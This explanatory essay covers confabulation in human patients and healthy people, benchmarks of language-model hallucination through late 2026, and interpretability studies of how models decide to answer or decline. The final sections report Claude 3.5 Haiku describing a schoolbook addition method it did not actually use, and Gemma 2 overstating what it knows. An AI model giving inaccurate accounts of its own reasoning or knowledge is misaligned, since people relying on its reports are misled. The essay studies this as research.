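Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa instead attribute confabulation to a failure of strategic retrieval, the deliberate process of searching memory and checking the results. On this view, C would have given fewer false answers if he had searched his memory more carefully or checked what came to mind against other things he knew.

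The two theories make different predictions about general knowledge. A memory from the wrong time can explain a false statement about last week, but does not easily explain one about history or science. A general failure of checking should affect both. *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011) describes a patient, TA, who confabulated about their own past, present surroundings and future, but not about impersonal facts. C's errors were also mainly personal. These cases fit a problem with time better than a general failure of checking. However, AB, an earlier patient of Kopelman's, confabulated about general knowledge too. Her case is harder to interpret because she also had cancer, which may have affected her brain.

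Schnider has another argument against the checking theory. His picture task predicts which patients will act on their confabulations, but ordinary tests of source memory, which take deliberate effort, do not. This is good evidence for a separate process in those patients, but it does not show whether the same process explains the errors of patients who only give wrong answers to a doctor's questions.

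A third group of explanations involves motivation. Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues noticed that confabulations tend to be more pleasant than the truth, and proposed that patients' wishes affect what they recall. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* reports that positive emotion did not affect the process Schnider describes, although supporters of his theory carried out the study. Wishes could still influence which false memory comes to mind, even if they don't explain why the patient accepts it. But wishes can't explain every case, since the lawyer's belief that she was late for court without her files was not comforting.

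Patients can use intact reasoning to defend a confabulation. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who has damage to the front of his brain. He correctly said that he was married with four children, but thought he had been married for four months instead of thirty years. When someone asked how he could have four children in that time, he said they were adopted. Henry understood the problem and gave an answer that would solve it, but the answer was false.

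### Paralysis and split brains

After a stroke, usually in the right half of the brain, some people deny that their left arm is paralysed. When asked to raise it, they may claim to have done so or blame tiredness or arthritis. The neurologist Joseph Babinski, who named this condition anosognosia in 1914, described a woman with it who seemed to have kept most of her mental abilities. Some of these patients have also lost feeling in the arm or pay little attention to that side of the body, so their mistake may come partly from missing information.

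In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied people whose surgeons had treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. They showed one patient, P.S., two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw, and the right half saw a snowy scene. He then chose matching pictures from a set, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right half controls. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

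The experimenters knew what each half had seen, so they had good reason to think that the half that saw the snow had chosen the shovel to match it. P.S.'s explanation made sense given what the speaking half knew, but that half hadn't chosen the shovel. The experiments involved very few people, all with long histories of epilepsy and major surgery, so they are weak evidence about how healthy people explain themselves.

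### Reasons that people give for their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that healthy people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements, and that when asked for a reason, they give one that seems plausible. In the best-known experiment, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked directly whether it had mattered, almost everyone said no.

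In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Learning pairs such as "ocean-moon" raised the chance that they would later give a related answer, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent, from 10% to 20%. They remembered the word pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said things like "My mother uses Tide".

People also reported influences that did not exist. In a third study, students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns. Some versions left out a description of her messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moved readers felt, but 86% of those who had read it said it made the passage more moving. Students who had read a version without it were shown the description afterwards and predicted much the same effect. This suggests that both groups relied on a general idea of what moves readers.

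These are group results, so it is hard to say that any particular person was wrong. If 10% of students name Tide without seeing the word pairs and 20% name it after seeing them, about half of those who named it after seeing the pairs would have done so anyway. For some of them, "My mother uses Tide" may be the real reason. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that another influence could have mattered more than the one they studied, and that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

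What the stocking experiment shows also depends on what we expect people to know about themselves. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may know that a pair felt softest without knowing that she was more likely to feel this about the last pair she touched. Nisbett and Wilson themselves doubted only people's explanations of why they felt or acted as they did. They accepted that people usually know what they are attending to, feeling and planning, as *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out.

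### Choice blindness

A card trick let researchers identify false explanations in individual people. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed the person the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) called this method choice blindness and presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

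The researchers excluded two people who had seen through the trick, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Counting every sign of detection, including those in interviews afterwards, raised the figure to no more than 26%. Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike.

The reasons people gave for the swapped faces were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as those they gave for their real choices. Some were certainly false. A person who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others described the original face, as when a person shown a solemn face said "she smiled". Many reasons, such as a nice nose, were too general to classify because they could apply to almost any face. The number of unnoticed swaps is therefore larger than the number of proven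 confabulations.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out another possibility, that participants noticed the trick but were too polite to say so. When the researchers described such a trick to people who had reported nothing, 84% said they would have noticed it. Someone who had noticed and kept quiet might say the same, but everyone then learned what had happened and had another chance to speak up.

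Later research gives the objection more support. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people in total. The program swapped eight of each person's choices, and participants afterwards tried to identify which ones.

| Experiment | Pictures | Swaps reported at the time | Reported then or identified later |
|---|---|---|---|
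| Johansson and colleagues | Faces, card trick | 13% | At most 26% |
| Grassi and colleagues, first experiment | Colour photographs, computer | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues, second experiment | Faces, computer | 60% | 72% |

With the colour photographs, participants later identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported. Of the ten people who had not mentioned any swap, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen, which is not confabulation if done knowingly.

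With faces, participants later identified only 20 of the 68 unreported swaps. But they also forgot many of the swaps they had reported, identifying only 53% of them. If they were equally likely to forget a swap they noticed but didn't report, they had originally noticed roughly half of the unreported swaps, after allowing for wrong guesses. Their pupils also widened after unreported swaps, as pupils do when people are surprised, although this doesn't prove that they were aware of the swaps.

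Computer experiments may not be a good guide to the card trick, because people more readily suspect a program error than a photograph changing in their hand. But detection isn't always high on a computer. In a Singaporean experiment, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants reported only 17% of swaps at the time. Adolescents reported about 10% in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, but more than half when asked afterwards. Choice blindness probably does occur, especially with unfamiliar faces, but treating the original 13% as the share of swaps that people notice greatly exaggerates it.

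### How often people are wrong about their reasons

Patients such as C and Henry show that a person can reason fluently from a false belief about himself. The card trick shows that healthy people can also explain a choice they didn't make. These findings don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary life, where nobody secretly swaps people's choices. Nisbett and Wilson also selected many of their situations because they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, although Nisbett and Wilson were often mistaken themselves about which influences would matter.

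Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied more ordinary decisions. People made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then said how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices to estimate how much each feature had influenced them. For the average person, the correlation between the reported and estimated figures was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. When people chose between films, the correlation was 0.57.

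Nisbett and Wilson had argued that even correct explanations come from general ideas about what influences people. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other people the same choices and paid them to work out what had mattered. These observers did worse, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so the people who made the choices seem to have known something the observers didn't.

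The task made it relatively easy for participants to know why they chose as they did. They knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and they could see all nine features. A home's size is also a much more obvious reason for a choice than a stocking's position in a row. Participants were less good at reporting their method of choosing, such as whether they had considered only the most important feature. Between 35% and 47% described it entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

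Some people described their choices almost perfectly and others did worse than chance. Morris and colleagues also gave them a test of reasoning ability, but scores did not reliably predict their accuracy. There was no sign of a strong relationship, though the study could have missed a weak one because each person's accuracy was estimated roughly, from only nine features.

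## Benchmarks: do more capable language models make fewer things up?

The leading language models of late 2026 give fewer wrong answers to hard factual questions than those of a year earlier. They can answer more of the questions correctly, and some are also less likely to guess when they can't. But equally capable models can still differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

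### Early tests in which newer or larger models did worse

In 2021, it looked as if larger models might be less truthful. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger versions of a model were generally less truthful than smaller ones, probably because they had learned their training text better, including myths such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

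The result depended partly on the scoring and the wording of the questions. An empty answer counted as truthful, which favoured small models, and when the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Post-training later corrected much of the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but that post-training improved its score a great deal.

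In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) gave several generations of models sums, anagrams and questions about geography and science, and sorted the responses into right, wrong and avoided. Later models got more right but avoided far fewer questions, so wrong answers made up a larger share of the responses that weren't right.

In April 2025, OpenAI reported a similar problem with its new reasoning models. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o1 was right 47% of the time and hallucinated 16% of the time. The newer o3 was right 59% of the time and hallucinated 33%, and the smaller o4-mini was right 36% of the time and hallucinated 48%. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more right ones and more wrong ones. If both figures are shares of all the questions, o1 gave neither a right nor a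 wrong answer to 37% of them, compared with only 8% for o3.

This trend did not last either. GPT-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI released four months after o4-mini, made about a third as many false statements on SimpleQA.

Earlier SimpleQA results show why greater capability can push the number of false statements either way. Wei, Karina and colleagues (2024), who introduced the test in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, reported these figures:

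| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each knew much more than their less capable counterparts, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. But GPT-4o made a third fewer false statements than GPT-4o mini, while Opus made nearly twice as many as Haiku. GPT-4o mini guessed at almost everything, so extra knowledge could only turn wrong answers into right ones. Haiku declined to answer three quarters of the questions. Opus answered many of those, and about half of the additional answers were wrong.

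### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, gives models from many developers the same test of knowledge and guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Only an expert would be likely to know the answers. One question is which county contained a 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case.

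The models have no search tool or documents to consult. They are told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong.

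Some of the marking rules are debatable. A response that admits ignorance but names two possible people counts as not attempted, even though it contains a guess. A response that gives a software version as "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" counts as wrong, although few people would call it a hallucination.

If *c* is the number of right answers, *p* the number partly right, *i* the number wrong and *a* the number of abstentions, the three main measures are:

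- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It leaves out the questions the model got right, so a rate of 88% does not mean that 88% of the model's answers are false. The share of all questions answered wrongly is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right.

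The net score subtracts one point for each error, so by the rule described earlier, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. A program that never answered would have come fourth among the 36 models in the original study, because only three scored above zero. The most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions.

GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour models from the same family. Most of the sources come from English-speaking countries. The benchmark tests only whether an answer is true, so it cannot distinguish between guesses, misconceptions and answers that contradict what the model believes. The MASK benchmark tries to detect the last of these.

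### Two equally capable models that guess differently

At the end of September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a tie between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both scored 53 on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks in areas such as coding, science and office work. Their results on AA-Omniscience were very different:

| Measure | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
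|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 63% |
| Hallucination rate | 15% | 51% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 7.5% | 19% |
| Partly right or not attempted | 42.5% | 18% |
| Right, of answers marked right or wrong | 87% | 77% |
| Net score | 42 | 43 |

The third, fourth and fifth rows are calculated from the first two. Argon didn't answer half the questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 15% of that half, or 7.5% of all questions. Astra answered considerably more questions correctly but gave about two and a half times as many wrong answers. These differences almost cancel out in the net score.

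Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, went further in the same direction as Astra. It had the highest accuracy in the September 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 67%, and a net score of 43. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. That is about 73% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

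Which of the three is best depends on the penalty for an error. Jackson and colleagues suggest half a point as a possible milder penalty. With that penalty, the same answers would give Fable 5.1 about 55 points, Astra 53 and Argon 46. With three points off for each error, Argon would score about 28, Astra about 5 and Fable 5.1 about −5. If their instructions had stated the larger penalty, the models might have abstained more, as the models Kalai and colleagues tested did.

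The hallucination rate also makes knowledgeable models look worse than they are. Suppose two models each answer 10% of all questions wrongly, but one gets 50% right and the other 80%. The first has a hallucination rate of 20% and the second a rate of 50%, although both would give a user the same number of false answers. The questions the second model fails are also likely to be harder, and may include more on which it has learned a convincing falsehood.

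At the other extreme, a model can have a low rate and know very little. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model with a rate that low abstains, or gives a partly right answer, on nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to.

### Comparing many models

In the original study, Jackson and colleagues compared the 36 models' results with their scores on the Intelligence Index and concluded that overall intelligence did not reliably predict either knowledge or a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on the Index but hallucinated often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking, which was stronger at general tasks.

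That comparison is cleaner than more recent ones because the Index did not yet include AA-Omniscience. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the Index weights accuracy on the benchmark at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5%, so cutting a model's hallucination rate from 51% to 15% would by itself add 1.8 points to its Index score.

A model's size, meaning how many adjustable values its network has, affects its knowledge more clearly than its guessing. Among models whose size is public, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Some small models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, had better net scores than others of similar or larger size.

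The next table groups results from different dates by company. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and those for GPT-5.5 come from the April 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

| Model | Results from | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
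| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Around the end of 2025 | 43% | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Around the end of 2025 | 54% | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | 55% | 50% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 50% | 15% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
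| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% |

(The last column is calculated, as are the hallucination rates of Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5.)

More capable models generally know more. When the benchmark appeared, no company's best model got more than 39% of the questions right, and by September 2026 the record was 67%. Argon is an exception, since it is far more capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro but its share of right answers was 5 percentage points lower. Some of that gap may come from caution, because a model that abstains more will also skip some questions it would have got right.

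Successive models have usually given fewer wrong answers, but not always. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave slightly more than Claude 4.1 Opus, and the number then fell with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 still gave slightly more wrong answers than the much weaker Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% of the questions right. But when Fable 5.1 gives an answer instead of declining to, it is right about 74% of the time, compared with 42% for Haiku.

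Willingness to guess doesn't consistently follow capability. Hallucination rates fell steeply in Google's models and rose in Anthropic's while both companies' models became more capable. Across the eleven models, the correlation between accuracy and hallucination rate is about 0.4, but it drops to about 0.1 without Haiku. The correlation between accuracy and total wrong answers is about −0.2, or about −0.5 without Haiku. These are rough figures from a few well-known models, and a full analysis would need every model on the leaderboard.

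The best evidence that developers can change how often a model guesses without changing how much it knows comes from Google. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. But accuracy hardly changed, with a March 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listing 56% for the older model and 55% for the newer one. The newer model made a little over half as many false statements. The most likely cause is post-training that rewards declining to answer, although the scores alone cannot confirm it.

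A model can lead in capability without this improvement, as GPT-5.5 did. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported that it came first on the Intelligence Index but was poor at distinguishing questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't. In April 2026 it also had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 57%, but its net score was 20, compared with 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

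Comparisons over time need some caution. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it grades this benchmark in August 2026, and scores rose slightly, but too little to explain a change of 30 points. Companies might also have trained their models on the tenth of the questions that are public. There is little sign of this, since net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models in October 2026.

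### The November 2026 figures

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed "saturated" questions, meaning those that had become too easy to separate the leading models. The edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from 1 November 2026 includes a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
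|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | At most 48% | 4% | 2–4% | At most 46 |

The only published figures are Carbon's and Argon's hallucination rates, Fable 5.1's accuracy and the first two net scores. The rest follow from the formulas and from Argon's net score not being in the top three. Carbon's results are better than Argon's because Carbon gives many more right answers and only slightly more wrong ones.

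Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. The article relied on Carbon's net score, which was the highest. Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, and Carbon had the second lowest.

It is unclear why Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% in a month. Artificial Analysis warns that changes between versions can reflect the new set of questions, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, so removing questions that Argon got right would not affect it. On the original 6,000 questions, Argon gave about 450 wrong answers and failed to give a full answer to about 2,550 others. Even if all 2,550 stayed in the test, the rate could be 4% only if no more than about 106 of the wrong answers also stayed. So if version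 1.1 is simply the old test with half the questions removed, that half must have included at least about three quarters of Argon's errors. Fable 5.1's rate changed much less, from about 73% to about 69%.

Another possibility is that Google changed the model. When Artificial Analysis first tested Argon, only selected users had access. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that Google then released it in the Gemini app and its search engine. Google may have trained the model further or altered its settings before that release, but this is a guess. Until someone tests the same version of Argon on both sets of questions, the fall from 15% to 4% is not good evidence of improvement.

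### Whether reasoning and search help

Reasoning helps most when a model can work out the answer, as in counting letters. It cannot supply a fact the model never learned, but it might help the model recognise that it can't answer. The SimpleQA results give some support to this. The reasoning model o1-mini answered about as few questions correctly as GPT-4o mini, but it abstained on 28.5% of them, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o mini, and answered 63.4% wrongly, compared with 90.5%. The two models also differed in their training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

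When a model already reasons at length, more reasoning makes little difference to recall. Many developers let users choose how much effort a model puts into an answer. Fable 5.1 got 66% of the AA-Omniscience questions right at its second-highest setting and 67% at its highest. GPT-5.5 similarly went from 56% to 57%. Astra's net score was 44 at its "high" setting and 43 at the next setting up. None of these results compares a model with and without reasoning. Longer reasoning did help some models considerably in Hu and colleagues' test, which required them to recall a fact and apply it.

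Search has a much larger effect on this kind of question. In *New tools for building agents* (2025), OpenAI reported that versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with web search got 90% and 88% of SimpleQA questions right. Without search, the two models scored 38% and 9% in Wei and colleagues' tests. Search therefore almost eliminated the more capable model's advantage. But SimpleQA suits search particularly well, because its questions have short answers that people have already found on the web. It also doesn't test long answers, where a model is more likely to misreport what it reads.

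AA-Omniscience tests models without search, so its hallucination rates are a poor estimate of how often an assistant with search makes things up. Knowledge may still matter when a model can search, because it has to know what to look for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. But Jackson and colleagues suggest that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku could work well with search even though they know little, because they are better at recognising when they need it. Both arguments are plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test either.

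### Consistent and erratic errors

A score for one attempt at each question also can't show whether a model would make the same mistake again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same tasks many times and divided the error into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

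incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high has an incoherence of 0. One that is usually a few degrees off but right on average has an incoherence of 1.

The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that was erratic. Larger models tended to be more consistent on easy tasks, but on hard ones their remaining errors were often at least as erratic as those of smaller models. A model can make fewer mistakes overall even as a larger share of its error becomes erratic.

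Asking a model the same question several times exposes erratic errors, such as DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday, but not consistent ones. If the errors that remain in more capable models are mostly erratic, this check should catch many of them. But Hägele and colleagues mainly studied tasks such as science questions and programming, so their results may not hold for the obscure facts in AA-Omniscience.

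## Looking inside language models, and giving them tests made for people

Language models often give measurable signs of doubt when they answer wrongly, even if the answer sounds certain. These signs reveal missing information better than they reveal false beliefs, and models are poor at reporting them.

### Asking the same question ten times

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to find answers that depend on chance. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib acts on, a model may correctly say "KRAS G12C" on one attempt and wrongly say "KRAS G12D" on another. Only the random draw that picks each next word differs between the attempts, which suggests that the model doesn't have the information.

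Comparing the wording of the answers would exaggerate the doubt, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. So the researchers had another language model check whether each of two answers implies the other. If so, the two go in the same group. The spread across groups is the semantic entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* × ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of answers in a group, and Σ means adding up over all the groups. (The main version weights each answer by its probability, but simple counting works about as well.) Suppose a model answers the sotorasib question ten times and says G12C six times, G12D three times and G12V once. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. Other sets of ten answers would give these results:

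| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All G12C, in ten different wordings | 0 |
| Six G12C, three G12D, one G12V | 0.90 |
| Ten different targets | 2.30 |
| All G12D | 0 |

The model in the last row is wrong every time but gets the same score as one that is right every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses misconceptions learned from training text, systematic errors of reasoning and lies told to get a reward. It can also raise false alarms, as when one model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, and the method counted these as different answers.

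The researchers tested six models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and simple arithmetic problems. Semantic entropy scored 0.79 on average, which means that if you pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one gets the more certain score 79% of the time. A measure that ignored meaning scored 0.69. Since semantic entropy is designed to catch only arbitrary errors, its success suggests that these made up a large share of the models' mistakes. But the results depend on the questions, since methods based on uncertainty did little better than chance on the paired scientists that Hu and colleagues used.

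Bigger models were no easier or harder to catch, with scores between 0.78 and 0.81 for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But another method, asking the model whether its own answer is true, seemed to work better in larger models. Self-assessment may therefore improve with capability, although the models tested date from 2023 and are weak by current standards.

A model's probabilities contain information about its ignorance that a single answer may not express. The doubt shows up in the spread of ten answers, and the model writes each one without access to the other nine. Farquhar and colleagues are therefore a little generous when they conclude that models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work had suggested, but "just don't know they know" it.

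### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of ignorance in the internal activity of two of Google's Gemma 2 models, and later in Llama 3.1 8B. They first asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the rest.

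A model's activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely means anything by itself. The researchers therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes the list as a combination of a few components from a much larger set. Many of these components respond to something a person can recognise. One was active almost only for known names, such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another almost only for unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented film *20 Angry Men*. The same two components distinguished known from unknown names for all four kinds of name. The unknown-name component was also more often active for songs released after the models' training data ended.

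These signals affect whether the model looks up facts. When a model answers a question about a person, certain parts of the network carry facts from the name to where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues found that these parts draw less on the name when it is unfamiliar. Strengthening the unknown-name component had the same effect even with a famous name.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduced related work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that model, any question in a conversation format activates components that favour declining to answer. Components for familiar names and known answers can then suppress the ones that favour declining. The name "Michael Jordan" causes this suppression, so the model answers that he plays basketball. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" doesn't, so the model replies that it can't find a record of him. Without the conversation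 format, Haiku behaves more like a base model, and it continued the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

### Switching the signals by hand

A component that is active when a model declines may not cause the refusal, so both groups of researchers changed the components and watched what the models did.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Strengthen the unknown-name component | Declined almost every question about unknown names |
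| Gemma 2 2B | Strengthen the known-name component | Declined slightly less often, and invented facts about Wilson Brown |
| Gemma 2 2B | Remove the unknown-name component | Declined much less often |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Strengthen known-answer components for Batkin | Named an apparently random sport, such as chess |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress known-answer components for Jordan | Sometimes answered "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
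| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Strengthen unknown-name components for Jordan | Did not decline |

These are good reasons to think that the signals help determine whether a model declines or invents an answer, but they are probably only part of the mechanism, as the last row suggests. The changes also had to be very large. Ferrando and colleagues pushed the component with about twice the strength of the total normal activity at that point in the network, so the model was far from its usual state. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the smallest model. Anthropic's researchers selected examples where their method had worked, so these don't show how often the same mechanism explains an answer.

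Ferrando and colleagues found their components in the base version of Gemma 2, and the same components controlled refusals in the chat version. So a base model may distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training may teach the assistant to refuse questions about the unfamiliar ones. This could explain how Google made Gemini 3.1 Pro guess much less than its predecessor without increasing its knowledge. But nobody outside Google can check this, because doing so requires access to the model's internal activity.

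### When a name is familiar but the answer isn't

The mechanism responds to the name, so it can fail when a model recognises someone but lacks the fact it was asked for. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he didn't write. When they asked the same question about their colleague Josh Batson, whose name is less well known, Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

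The known-name components were weakly active for Karpathy and suppressed the components that lead the model to decline. When the researchers turned the known-name components down far enough, the model declined. The invented answer was therefore a sensible guess that a check for familiarity failed to stop. A similar mechanism might account for some of the invented references that Kalai and colleagues' theory explains poorly.

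Knowing more could make such misfires more or less common. A more capable model recognises more names, and it can make this error with any name it recognises but knows little else about. But it also knows more facts about each name, which could make the error less likely. People who feel knowledgeable about finance have a similar problem when they claim to recognise invented terms.

A model can also recognise a name and get a fact about it wrong, so a signal that the name is familiar does not show whether the fact is true. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when the prompt is in Arabic. The author could still control the model's behaviour by changing its familiarity signals.

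### False accounts of their own working

Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, at about 92. Another computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

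Haiku added correctly but gave a wrong explanation of how it did so. The researchers suggest that a model learns to add and to explain addition through separate processes. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and that process doesn't require the explanation to match what the network does. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar claim about people, although Morris and colleagues found that people can explain their ordinary choices better than an observer can. But an observer who knew only school arithmetic could have written Haiku's explanation.

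Models can also misreport what they know. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B to answer yes or no to whether it was sure it knew a name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the known-name component pushed it only slightly further towards "yes". The component therefore affected whether the model declined a question much more than what it said when asked directly about its knowledge. Developers who want to find out whether a model can tell what it knows may learn more from its refusals than from asking it.

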